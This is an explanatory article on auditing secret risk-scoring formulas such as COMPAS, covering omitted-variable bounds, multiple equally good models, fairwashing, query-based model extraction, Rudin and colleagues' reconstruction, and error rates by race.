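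For the formula 2X + 3Z with a correlation of 0.5, the copy's weight was 3.5 and its RMSE was 2.6. If the auditor judges that unseen features could explain at most 25% of the variation in X, the copy's weight is off by at most 1.5, so the true weight is between 2 and 5. The true weight is 2, the lower end of that range, because Z explains exactly 25% of the variation in X.

The answer is reliable only if that judgement is. When the correlation between X and Z was 0.9, the copy's weight was 4.7 and its RMSE was 1.3. Allowing 25% again gives a range of 3.9 to 5.5, which is narrower but wrong, because Z explains 81% of the variation in X in this case. Allowing for 81% would widen the range to between 2.0 and 7.4.

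A close match does help answer the narrower question of whether X matters at all. The software guide *sensemakr*, by Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, explains how strong an unseen feature would have to be to account for a weight entirely. In a copy with only one feature, unseen features would have to explain a share of the variation in X at least equal to the copy's R² before X's true weight could be zero. That means at least 64% for an R² of 0.64 and 93% for an R² of 0.93. The auditor doesn't need to know how many unseen features there are, because the calculation covers their combined effect, including nonlinear effects.

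Claims about race are much easier to overturn when the copy is poor. For example, a copy might have an RMSE of two points on a 10-point scale, like the best copy of COMPAS, and add 0.6 points for membership of one of two equally large groups. If the other features barely predict group membership, unseen features that explain just 2% of its variation could account for all 0.6 points. The groups' averages on those unseen features would need to differ by only about 0.3 standard deviations. Differences of that size in employment or schooling are common, so an auditor with such a copy shouldn't claim that the formula uses race.

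An auditor can choose a reasonable limit by comparing the unseen features with a known one. Suppose past arrests explain 5% of the variation in group membership that the other features leave unexplained. Unseen features with an equally strong link to group membership could shift the weight on race in this copy by nearly a point. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that using the known feature's figures for the unseen ones can make the possible error look too small, and their software corrects for this.

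Auditors can similarly bound the size of disparities in decisions. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, a later version of the work by Jung and colleagues, bounds the true disparity between groups using one number, the average gap between people's true and estimated risk.

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can sometimes set limits on the treatment rate among patients in need, without assuming anything about how strong the unseen factors are. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without a drug, and doctors treat 50. Even if those 50 include all 10 patients who would have survived anyway, doctors must have treated at least 40 of the 90 who needed the drug. The treatment rate among patients in need is therefore between 44% and 56%, whatever the doctors knew about them. If the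 range for one racial group lies entirely above the range for another, differences in unseen need can't explain the gap.

Byun and colleagues used the method to study who received the Covid-19 drug Paxlovid. It requires data from before the drug was available, to show how many patients would have died without it, and it assumes that patients' underlying risk has not changed since. They also calculated narrower ranges by limiting how strong the unseen factors could be. They found a racial gap that unseen factors could not explain, even if those factors were as strong as important recorded ones.

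## Why different formulas can match the same scores

Suppose a county releases each person's score, number of past arrests and number of past charges, and everyone in the file has exactly as many charges as arrests. The agency's secret formula is

score = 2 × arrests + 1 × charges

If each person in the file has as many charges as arrests, an auditor who knows that the formula is a weighted sum of the two can learn that the weights add up to 3, but not what each weight is. Putting all 3 points on arrests reproduces every score, and so does putting all 3 on charges. So does adding 5 points for each arrest and subtracting 2 for each charge. Regression software will usually give an answer anyway, but the answer depends on the program, because some programs drop one of the columns and others split the weight evenly.

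The copies disagree when someone's arrests and charges differ. A person with four arrests and one charge has a real score of 9, but the three copies give 12, 3 and 18. The arrests-only and charges-only copies both have an R² of 1, but an auditor with the first would report that the agency penalises people heavily for arrests that never led to a charge, while an auditor with the second would report that it ignores such arrests.

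### Features that are nearly the same

Two features are rarely exact duplicates. If they differ for even a few people, least squares can separate their weights, as long as the auditor has every input and the right form of equation. But auditors usually lack some inputs, which can distort the weights of the best-fitting copy. Copies that fit almost as well are therefore worth considering too, and there are many of them when features are highly correlated.

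Suppose arrests and convictions each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and the real score is

score = 2 × arrests + 1 × convictions + M

where M is the contribution of missing features. M has a standard deviation of 2 points and is unrelated to arrests and convictions. Moving δ points of weight from one feature to the other adds δ² × 2 × (1 − 0.95), or 0.1δ², to an average squared error of 4.

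| Weight on arrests | Weight on convictions | RMSE of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.10 |
| 4 | −1 | 2.10 |

One of these copies ignores arrests and another gives them twice their true weight, yet their errors are only 5% larger than the best copy's. In a large file, the copy with the true weights would still have slightly smaller errors than the others, but only because M is unrelated to arrests and convictions in this example.

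### People who are not in the file

Formulas can also match the same scores because the file lacks the people they would score differently. For example, one formula might have a special rule for 17-year-olds when the file contains none. Most files leave out most kinds of people. Eighteen yes-or-no features have 262,144 possible combinations, so a file of 7,000 people covers less than 3% of them. If the formula could take any form, the auditor could learn nothing from the file about the other combinations. But a weighted sum of 18 features has only 19 unknown numbers (18 weights and a constant), and the auditor can find them from a reasonably varied file. The copy's scores for nearly all combinations therefore depend on the form the auditor assumes. This makes a published equation like the one for COMPAS valuable even without its weights.

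More records from the same place may not help tell the formulas apart. If a county's prosecutors charge everyone the police arrest, the next 10,000 people will also have equal numbers of arrests and charges. Records from a county whose prosecutors drop many cases would be more useful.

### How much a good copy could rely on a feature

Instead of reporting one copy's weights, an auditor can report the range found among all good copies. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this range *model class reliance*. They first measure how much a single model relies on a feature by scrambling it, which means giving each person the value of someone else chosen at random:

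reliance = average squared error with the feature scrambled / average squared error without scrambling

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling doesn't change the model's accuracy, and a reliance of 2 means that scrambling doubles the squared error.

The auditor then chooses a family of models, such as all weighted sums, and a tolerance, such as 10% more squared error than a well-fitting reference model. The models within the tolerance form a *Rashomon set*, named after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance of any model in the set. Listing the whole set is generally impractical, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) explains, so researchers sample from it or search it for models with a particular property. Fisher and colleagues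 search for the models with the lowest and highest reliance.

In the example with arrests and convictions, reliance on arrests is 3.0 for the copy with the true weights. A 10% tolerance admits copies with an RMSE of up to 2.10, and their reliance on arrests ranges from 1.0 to about 8.1. Outside knowledge can narrow this range. An auditor who is sure that convictions never lower the score can rule out the copy that gives convictions a weight of −1, which lowers the maximum to about 5.7.

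Fisher and colleagues also define a stricter version, which scrambles a feature only among people who have the same values for the other features. It measures how much a model uses information that the other features don't supply. In the example, this measure ranges only from 1.0 to about 1.4, because a person's convictions already provide most of the information that their arrests would add.

Giving a separate range for each input's importance can hide a trade-off, since a good copy can leave out arrests or convictions but not both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) found something similar in models that predict reoffending among 7,214 Broward County defendants. Some good models did not rely on race, and those that did tended not to rely on the person's prior record.

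### The range for COMPAS

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS's violent-crime scores, using ProPublica's records of 3,373 Black and white defendants. They used 500 of these defendants to set up a family of flexible models and the other 2,873 to calculate the ranges, allowing about 10% more squared error than the reference model. They scrambled race and sex together rather than calculating a range for race alone.

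| Features scrambled | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of priors and whether the charge is a felony | 1.77 | 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good copies of COMPAS use neither race nor sex, while others rely on one or both, so an auditor can't tell from these data whether COMPAS uses race. The table does support the claim that race and sex matter less to the scores than age and criminal record, because the two ranges don't overlap, although their 95% intervals overlap slightly.

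Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play "somewhere between a null role and a modest role". "Modest" may be too mild for the upper end, a reliance of 1.56. If a copy with an RMSE of two points added about two points to the score of everyone in one of two equally large groups, an auditor would measure that same reliance, and the added points would be enough to move some people from low risk to medium.

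All of these claims depend on the assumption that at least one model within the tolerance relies on race and sex, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. In simulations, the method's intervals usually contained the true reliance when the models' form was moderately wrong, but not when it was badly wrong. Larger samples generally made the problem worse, because they narrowed the intervals around a wrong value. The assumption is hard to check for COMPAS because its questions on work and schooling are missing from the data.

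### Copies that look fairer than the original

Copies that closely match a model's decisions can also differ in how fair they make the model look. Suppose a model approves loans for 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women. A copy that rejects five of the approved men and approves five of the rejected women agrees with the model on 95% of people, but its gap between men's and women's approval rates is 10 percentage points instead of 20. A 10-point change is the largest that 5% disagreement allows here.

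Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a company could search for such a copy deliberately and present it to critics as an explanation of its model. They trained two random forests to stand in for secret models. One predicted high income from census data, and the other predicted reoffending from ProPublica's data, so neither was COMPAS itself. Their program then searched for short lists of if-then rules that gave low values of

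(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Raising β gives more weight to looking fair, and raising λ favours shorter lists. The researchers picked the list that agreed most often with the original from the resulting lists that had no more than half its unfairness.

| What the original predicted | Groups | Agreement with the original | Original's gap | Copy's gap |
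|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | sex | 90.8% | 13 points | 5.8 points |
| Reoffending | race | 74.8% | 17 points | 8.0 points |

The reoffending copy disagrees with the original on about a quarter of the people, so it should not convince a careful auditor. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, got closer matches with logistic regressions as copies. Copies with less than half the original's unfairness still agreed with it on more than 92% of people for census income, 96% for a bank's marketing, 90% for credit-card default and 81% for reoffending. The credit-card result is less impressive because the original models had unfairness gaps of only 1 to 4 points, which left little to hide, compared with 14 to 31 points for the reoffending models.

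Testing the copies on new people did not expose them, because they still matched the original about as well and still looked fairer. Some also matched models they were not built to imitate. One copy agreed with a neural network on 95% of people, and with three other models trained on the same census data on 93 to 95%.

An independent auditor has no reason to make the target look fair, but can choose from just as many copies. A hostile critic could pick one that looks less fair than the original. Auditors can guard against the suspicion that they did this by reporting the range of unfairness among all copies that match the original about equally well, as Aïvodji and colleagues did in their 2021 study.

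### Can anyone detect a misleading copy?

In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues look for manipulation in the pattern of a copy's errors. In the loan example, all the copy's errors go against men or in favour of women, whereas an honest copy would tend to make similar errors in both groups. Their test compares the two groups' error rates and reports manipulation if the difference exceeds a threshold. When they halved the racial gap in decision trees that imitated a random forest on ProPublica's data, their measure of the difference quadrupled.

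Honest copies complicate the test, because they can also look fairer than the original. Let T be the share of the original's approvals that the copy also approves, and F the share of its rejections that the copy approves. If T and F are the same in both groups, then

copy's gap = (T − F) × original's gap

With T at 90% and F at 10%, an honest copy shrinks a 20-point gap to 16 points. The threshold has to allow for this, and a company that knows about the test can exploit that allowance. For a model with a gap of 21.4 points, Shamsabadi and colleagues found a copy with no gap that passed at a threshold of 0.2. At 0.1, the fairest copy that passed had a gap of 10.7 points, so the company could still hide half of the disparity.

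The auditor in this test could measure the real gap directly, so the test is more useful for judging whether a company manipulated its explanation than whether its decisions were unequal.

### Choosing the cases to score

An auditor with query access can enter a made-up person with a combination of values that is missing from the file. In the example with arrests and charges, one such query is enough to find the weights. The auditor enters four arrests and one charge, and the system returns 9. The auditor already knows from the file that the two weights add up to 3, so the weight must be 2 for arrests and 1 for charges.

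Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, explain how to do this for a whole logistic regression. If the system returns an exact probability p, the auditor can convert it back into the weighted sum inside the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The auditor chose every x, so each query gives one linear equation. The formula has n unknown weights and one unknown constant, so n + 1 queries determine it exactly if none of the equations follows from the others. The table shows three queries to a made-up formula with two yes-or-no features.

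| Past arrest | Unemployed | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| yes | no | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| no | yes | 0.25 | −1.10 |

The constant is −2.20, and the weights are 0.81 for a past arrest and 1.10 for unemployment. The auditor can check the form of the equation with a fourth query, for an unemployed person with a past arrest. A plain logistic regression with these weights must return 0.43, so any other answer means the formula treats the combination specially.

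Tramèr and colleagues recovered all their two-class logistic regressions this way, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Two decision trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries, and a small neural network took 11,125 before the copy agreed with it on 99.96% of test cases. Some kinds of model can take up to a hundred times as many queries if the system returns only its decision, without a probability. The researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, mostly on public data, and the commercial services they tested returned very precise probabilities, whereas outsiders have no such access to a court's risk score.

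In principle, an auditor could solve the same equations using public records, if the records included every input and the exact probability for n + 1 suitably different people. But records contain only the cases that happened to occur, often with some inputs missing. If two features are equal for everyone in the records, the auditor can't tell how the formula divides the weight between them, even with 10,000 records.

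An auditor without query access can still build two rival copies and list the kinds of people whose scores differ most between them. The auditor can then look for real scores of such people by requesting records from another county or asking for volunteers.

### What records and queries leave undecided

If two formulas would produce exactly the same records, no analysis of those records can tell which one the owner uses. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) makes this precise for audits of AI agents, using a standard statistical argument that applies equally well to scores. Suppose one possible formula uses race, and another uses an undisclosed feature that matches race for everyone in the file. Whatever method the auditor follows, it will conclude "uses race" equally often under either formula. If the auditor declines to give a verdict with probability r, then under at least one of the formulas

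probability of a wrong verdict ≥ (1 − r) / 2

An auditor who declines a fifth of the time will therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time under one of the two formulas. Better statistics can't lower that minimum, and neither can more records in which the two features still match. To lower it, the auditor has to decline more often or find a different kind of evidence, such as the answer to a query.

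Auditors can answer some questions without the formula. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method for auditing a system that scores texts. The method calculates an interval for the system's unfairness and chooses which texts to query. This resembles model class reliance, except that the auditor can narrow the interval by requesting more scores. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) treats the audit as a statistical test that stops once the evidence is strong enough. It also cautions that a gap in scores is only a proxy for a gap in decisions.

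An auditor also can't learn from queries whom the owner scores. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that an auditor who queries a platform without knowing the make-up of its users gets a biased estimate of its fairness. For example, if a formula adds points only after a fifth arrest, the gap between two groups depends on how many people in each have that many arrests. Even with a perfect copy of the formula, the auditor needs records to count them.

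Owners may want to restrict which queries auditors can make. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes that the auditor choose from a pool of inputs that the owner has prepared to reveal little about the model. This would protect trade secrets, but an owner with something to hide could leave out the inputs that would distinguish a fair formula from an unfair one.

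An owner who recognises an audit could also answer the queries with a fairer formula than the one in daily use. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) presents a method that checks for such manipulation by looking for inconsistencies between sources. In experiments on census income data, the method succeeded 80% of the time in catching owners who changed answers at random. Released scores can also help detect manipulation. An auditor who has all the inputs for some real people can submit them as queries and check whether the system returns the scores those people received.

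## The COMPAS reconstructions and their conflicting conclusions

Two groups studied COMPAS scores from Broward County and came to opposite conclusions about race, although their numbers were closer than their conclusions. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of similar age and record. In 2020 Rudin and colleagues concluded that the scores depend at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history.

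### ProPublica's regression

Besides comparing error rates by race, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the general recidivism scores of 6,172 defendants. It predicts the probability p that a person scored medium or high (5 or more) instead of low. Leaving out the terms for sex and for other racial groups, the equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.53 + 0.48 × Black + 1.31 × under 25 − 1.36 × over 45 + 0.27 × priors − 0.31 × misdemeanour + 0.69 × reoffended

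ProPublica's regression gives an 18% chance of a medium or high score to a white man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and does not reoffend in the next two years. A Black man who matches him on everything else has a 26% chance, which is 45% higher, the figure ProPublica published. The percentage gap is smaller when the white man's chance is higher. If both men had five priors, their chances would be 45% and 57%, and the Black man's would be only 26% higher. The same kind of regression on the violent-crime scores of 4,020 people gave a gap of 77%.

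The equation fixes in advance how age and criminal history can matter. Everyone from 25 to 45 counts as the same age, and a tenth prior offence adds as much as the first. If real scores fall steadily between 25 and 45, and the Black defendants in that band are younger on average than the white ones, the regression will attribute some of the effect of youth to race. Rudin and colleagues found that the median age at scoring was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so both medians are in the middle band. (In a 2019 preprint, Rudin and colleagues wrote that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published version correctly describes the three bands.)

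Rudin and colleagues also object that the regression includes reoffending in the two years after the score, which COMPAS could not have used. That would be a mistake in a copy of the formula. But the reporters explain in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* that they used the regression to account for different reoffending rates. They wanted to find out whether people who behaved the same way afterwards had received the same scores, which is a reasonable question but a different one from what the formula contains.

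The data had errors too. ProPublica matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. One of its published examples was a white man with a score of 1 and a listed record of three drink-driving offences and a battery. Rudin and colleagues found only two drink-driving cases for him in the county's court database, both from the same day.

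Such errors probably did not create the race result. Rudin and colleagues rebuilt the features from the raw records, ran the same regression on 5,759 people, and got a slightly larger race coefficient of 0.52, but the coefficient for each prior offence fell from 0.27 to 0.16. Being Black therefore carried the same weight as 1.8 prior offences in ProPublica's version and 3.4 in theirs. An auditor could rely on the direction of the race result, but not on its size relative to the effect of a criminal record.

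### The lowest score at each age

Rudin and colleagues wanted to recover part of the formula itself. They used the raw scores, which the software later ranks from 1 to 10, and added the county's probation records to ProPublica's data. The table shows how many of the questionnaire items they could compute.

| Subscale | Score that uses it | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | general | 4 of 4 |
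| History of violence | violent | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | violent | 3 of 5 |
| Work and education | both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | general | 0 of 10 |

They therefore had 4 of the 26 items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the violent one, plus both ages. One of the eleven was useless, because nobody in the data had a charge under the Florida statute they used to identify family violence. They may also have been missing other inputs to the general score, since Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* lists criminal associates and early delinquency among its main factors, and neither is in the table.

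With this many missing features, an ordinary regression could badly misstate the effect of age. Rudin and colleagues avoided this by looking at the lowest score at each age instead of the average.

Suppose a score is the sum of an age part and other parts, for arrests, work and so on, that can't be negative. Three 30-year-olds have raw scores of −3.2, −2.5 and −1.0. The age part for 30-year-olds can't be more than −3.2, because the other parts only add to it. If the first person has nothing that adds to the score, the age part is exactly −3.2. The auditor doesn't need to know why the other two scored higher. Repeating this at every age shows how the age part changes with age, even if most of the other features are missing.

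The manual's equation for the violent score multiplies age and age at first arrest by fixed weights, so the lowest scores for people whose first arrest was at their current age should lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found that they lie on a curve instead. They fitted the curve for each score to about a hundred people with no recorded criminal history, after discarding fewer than ten whose ages seemed wrong. The table gives values calculated from their fitted curves.

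| Age | Lowest violent score | Change per extra year | Lowest general score | Change per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −1.88 | −0.205 | −1.19 | −0.056 |
| 25 | −2.86 | −0.070 | −1.58 | −0.056 |
| 35 | −3.55 | −0.040 | −2.12 | −0.033 |
| 50 | −4.17 | −0.026 | −2.58 | −0.021 |
| 60 | −4.43 | −0.026 | −2.79 | −0.021 |

An extra year lowers the violent score about eight times as much at 18 as at 50, which is far from a straight line. A line from the lowest violent score at 18 to the lowest at 60 would pass through −2.9 at 35, but some 35-year-olds score about 0.6 points lower. Features missing from the data can't explain these low scores, because they only add points. The manual's linear formula could still be right if every 18-year-old and every 60-year-old in the data had extra points from something unrecorded, but that is hard to believe of both groups.

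On both curves, the youngest adults have the highest minimum score. This is further evidence that missing features caused the low scores that Tan and colleagues' mimic model gave 18- and 19-year-olds.

Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University, in her commentary *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, calls the reconstruction "methodical statistical detective work".

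### What the curve depends on

The method needs four assumptions, and outsiders can check each of them only in part.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| At most ages, the data include someone first arrested at that age who has the lowest possible value on every subscale | There are people with no recorded criminal history at most ages | Their answers about work, schooling and drugs |
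| The score is a sum of separate parts, one for each input | Once the age curve is removed, adding age to a model hardly improves its predictions | Whether missing features combine with age |
| Only the two ages can lower a score | The signs in the manual's equation, and common sense | The real weights |
| The lowest score at each age belongs to people first arrested at that age, with zero on every subscale | Most people near the lower edge fit this description as far as the records go | The subscales with no data |

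The first assumption matters most. At many ages, several people share the same lowest score, in one case seven. Rudin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that nothing was adding to those people's scores. They argue that if unrecorded answers were adding points, those points would have to vary systematically with age to produce such a smooth edge. The evidence is weakest for the steep part of the curve below age 22, because teenagers have had less time to finish school or learn a trade, but the curve for the violence score still bends without that part.

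There are also more young people than old people in the data, and the lowest of many scores tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. To check whether this had affected the curve's shape, Rudin and colleagues redrew it using at most 150 people of each age, and it hardly changed.

The example of a 51-year-old in Northpointe's manual provides another check on the curve. Changing his age to 25 and his age at first arrest from 33 to 16 should raise his raw score by between 1.0 and 1.5 points, if his norm group is the one whose cut-points Northpointe prints. If the curve reflects only current age, it predicts a rise of 1.33. A straight line could also predict a rise in that range, so the check supports the curve's scale more than its shape. However, the curve drops below −4.06 from age 48, and nobody in Northpointe's reference sample scored lower than that. The sample may have included few older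 people with clean records, or Broward County may have used a different version of the score.

The curve shows the sum of two age parts, one for current age and one for age at first arrest, because the two ages are the same for everyone whose score defines the curve. Rudin and colleagues attribute it to current age because they found no smooth lower edge when they plotted scores against age at first arrest. That seems plausible, but the two parts can't be separated using the lowest scores alone.

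### Northpointe's defence of its manual

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in the same journal that the critics had mistaken a "clearly informal description" of the violent score for a complete technical one. They said the guide is for practitioners and the transformation of variables is beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and question whether the description is informal, since it is an equation.

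Northpointe has a point about the guide's purpose, since the company's web page for equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) describes it as an overview. But the 2012 edition also explains in words that each item in the equation is "multiplied by a weight" and that the weighted items are then added together, which a careful reader would take as the calculation.

The reply does not rebut the finding about age. Jackson and Mendoza did not say the effect of age is linear, and their mention of transformations suggests it isn't. Rudin and colleagues propose that the real equation applies an undisclosed function to age before weighting it, which would be consistent with both the curve and the reply.

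They are less convincing when they blame the manual for ProPublica's treatment of age. ProPublica used three age bands instead of the manual's straight line, so the manual's error can't have caused that choice. But secrecy did prevent the reporters from checking whether their bands were suitable.

Northpointe also objected to the test of whether age affects the score beyond the curve. Rudin and colleagues had subtracted the curve from the general score and trained models to predict the remainder, with and without current age. The error of their boosted trees was 0.507 with age and 0.513 without it. Northpointe noted that both versions included age at first arrest, which is a good guide to current age for anyone whose first arrest was recent. The objection is fair, because the models without current age still had some of the same information. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had found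 no effect of age at first arrest, but that doesn't fix the problem with the test. The objection weakens the claim that age affects the score only through the curve, but it doesn't cast doubt on the curve itself.

The two sides also argued about how many questions COMPAS uses. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, equivant wrote that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern people's needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Rudin and colleagues accept in their rejoinder that the violent score uses at most 26 of the 137 items. These numbers are compatible if equivant counts each subscale as one input. The manual lists five inputs for the violent score, so the six may refer to the general score.

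Northpointe is right about this, although the larger number is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 university report, describes COMPAS as combining information from 137 questions. The correction helps the reconstruction, because it means that only 15 of the violent score's questionnaire items were missing, rather than more than a hundred.

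### Charges, arrests and criminal history

After subtracting the age curve, Rudin and colleagues looked for the effect of criminal history in what was left. They plotted the remainder of the general score against the number of prior charges and against the total of all four criminal involvement items. Neither plot had a smooth lower edge, and flexible models predicted the remainder poorly. The violent score had a clear lower edge when they plotted it against the total for past violence, but subtracting that effect changed little. They concluded that both scores depend only weakly on criminal history.

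Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. One arrest can lead to several charges. Rudin and colleagues had used charges because the arrest records did not give the offence, which they needed for the violence items. For their rejoinder, they treated all charges with the same date as one arrest and repeated the analysis of the general score. The lower edge was somewhat clearer this time, and they wrote that cleaner records might make it possible to recover the effect of criminal history.

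Northpointe's objection was therefore at least partly right. The weak effect of criminal history in the original analysis may have come from counting the wrong thing.

Rudin and colleagues also list people with long records and low violent scores. One man had 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and scored 1. They argue that such a score should be impossible unless someone entered the data wrongly or left some out. Data errors are a real possibility, but age could also explain the low scores. On their own curve, a 60-year-old starts at a raw score of −4.43, and Northpointe's printed cut-points turn anything below −2.5 into a 1 or 2. A criminal record could therefore add almost two points to his raw score without taking him above a 2. The list omits ages, so readers can't tell which explanation fits.

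### Race after subtracting age

To test whether the scores depended on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each score and trained models to predict the remainder. The models used both ages and the available criminal history items, first without race and then with it. The table shows the root mean squared errors in raw score points.

| | Linear model | Random forest | Boosted trees | Support vector machine |
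|---|---|---|---|---|
| General score, without race | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| General score, with race | 0.562 | 0.524 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| Violent score, without race | 0.472 | 0.460 | 0.452 | 0.462 |
| Violent score, with race | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.443 | 0.447 |

Adding race reduced the boosted trees' error on the general score by about 3%, from 0.521 to 0.506. Rudin and colleagues consider this a small difference and conclude that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

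A small change in error can hide a noticeable gap between groups. If a sample contains two equally large groups, and people in one score β points higher than otherwise similar people in the other, adding group membership to the model reduces the average squared error by β²/4. Here

β = 2 × √(0.521² − 0.506²) ≈ 0.25 points

The gap would be larger if the other features partly predicted race, because the model without race would already have captured some of it. This is only a rough estimate, since the real data contain more than two racial groups. Overfitting could also explain some of the boosted trees' improvement. It is less likely to explain the improvement in the linear model, whose errors imply a gap of about 0.22.

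On the general score's age curve, 0.25 points corresponds to about four years of age for someone in their twenties. For the violent score, the boosted trees imply a gap of about 0.18 points. That score's middle bands are about 0.25 points wide under Northpointe's printed cut-points, so the gap would be enough to move many people up one band.

ProPublica's result was about the same size. In its regression, being Black raised the log odds of a medium or high score 36% as much as being under 25 did, compared with being 25 to 45. If typical ages in those two bands are 21 and 33, the general curve puts them 0.67 points apart, and 36% of that is 0.24 points. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that the two analyses found similar gaps and described them differently. ProPublica compared Black and white defendants' chances of crossing a threshold, while Rudin and colleagues looked at how much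 race improved predictions for everyone.

The age bands may still have inflated ProPublica's estimate. Rudin and colleagues did not report repeating its regression with the age curve in place of the bands, which would have been the most direct test. They also did not report a new race test after switching from charges to arrests. Better arrest counts might shrink the gap if some of the effect of criminal history had been attributed to race because criminal history was poorly measured.

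Rudin and colleagues argue more convincingly that an accurate model containing race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses it, since Fisher and colleagues found good copies both with and without race. COMPAS doesn't ask about race, so any remaining gap more likely comes from answers that correlate with it. The twelve items on work and education are obvious candidates.

Much of the score also remains unexplained. Even with race included, the best model of the violent score was off by 0.44 points, nearly the width of two middle bands. Racial differences in the missing answers could account for the gap that both groups found, or the gap could come partly from badly measured criminal records. Neither analysis can distinguish between these explanations.

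Northpointe told Rudin and colleagues that agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its variables and logic. They replied that the people being scored do not have that access. According to their rejoinder, the company was trying to make the model public under a patent. Published weights would settle how the score varies with age. An auditor would also need defendants' answers to the questions about work and education to measure how much those questions add to the racial gap.

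## Testing a score by its outcomes

Nobody outside Northpointe has recovered the whole COMPAS formula, but anyone with the scores and later court records can count how often the score was wrong and for which people. An outcome audit needs three facts about each person: the real score, what happened afterwards, and the person's group, such as race or sex. It doesn't need the features, the weights or a list of the questions, so it isn't affected by the missing answers about work and schooling that hampered every attempt to copy COMPAS.

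The auditor still has to choose a cutoff score, an outcome and a follow-up period. ProPublica treated a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. It took the two-year period from Northpointe's description of what the score predicts. But Broward County mainly used the score to decide whom to release before trial, and two years can run past the end of the case, as Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021). The audit therefore tested the company's claim about the score more directly than it tested the county's use of it.

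### Error rates and calibration

Suppose a score sorts 100 people into three bands, and the auditor finds out who reoffended.

| Band | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Medium | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| High | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Suppose also that the agency flags everyone in the medium and high bands. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the agency flagged, which is 20 out of 60, or 33%. The *false negative rate* is the share of reoffenders whom it did not flag, which is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

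In the table, 20% of people in the low band reoffended, 50% in the medium band and 75% in the high band. The score would be well *calibrated* if its owner had predicted those percentages. COMPAS scores come with no such percentages, so auditors test their calibration by checking whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. A simpler check, *predictive parity*, compares precision between groups, using only the people above the threshold. Precision here is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

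The false positive rate matters most to defendants who don't reoffend, because it is the chance that the score would label such a person dangerous. A judge who sees a high score doesn't yet know whether the defendant will reoffend, so precision, the share of people labeled dangerous who do reoffend, is more useful to the judge.

### COMPAS by race

ProPublica published the counts behind its analysis, so readers can calculate every rate themselves. "Flagged" here means a score of 5 or more.

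| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of unflagged people who reoffended | 35% | 29% |

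Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score (5 or more). Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. The ratio of Black to white false positive rates rose to three to one when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, which addresses some critics' objection that 5 was too low a threshold.

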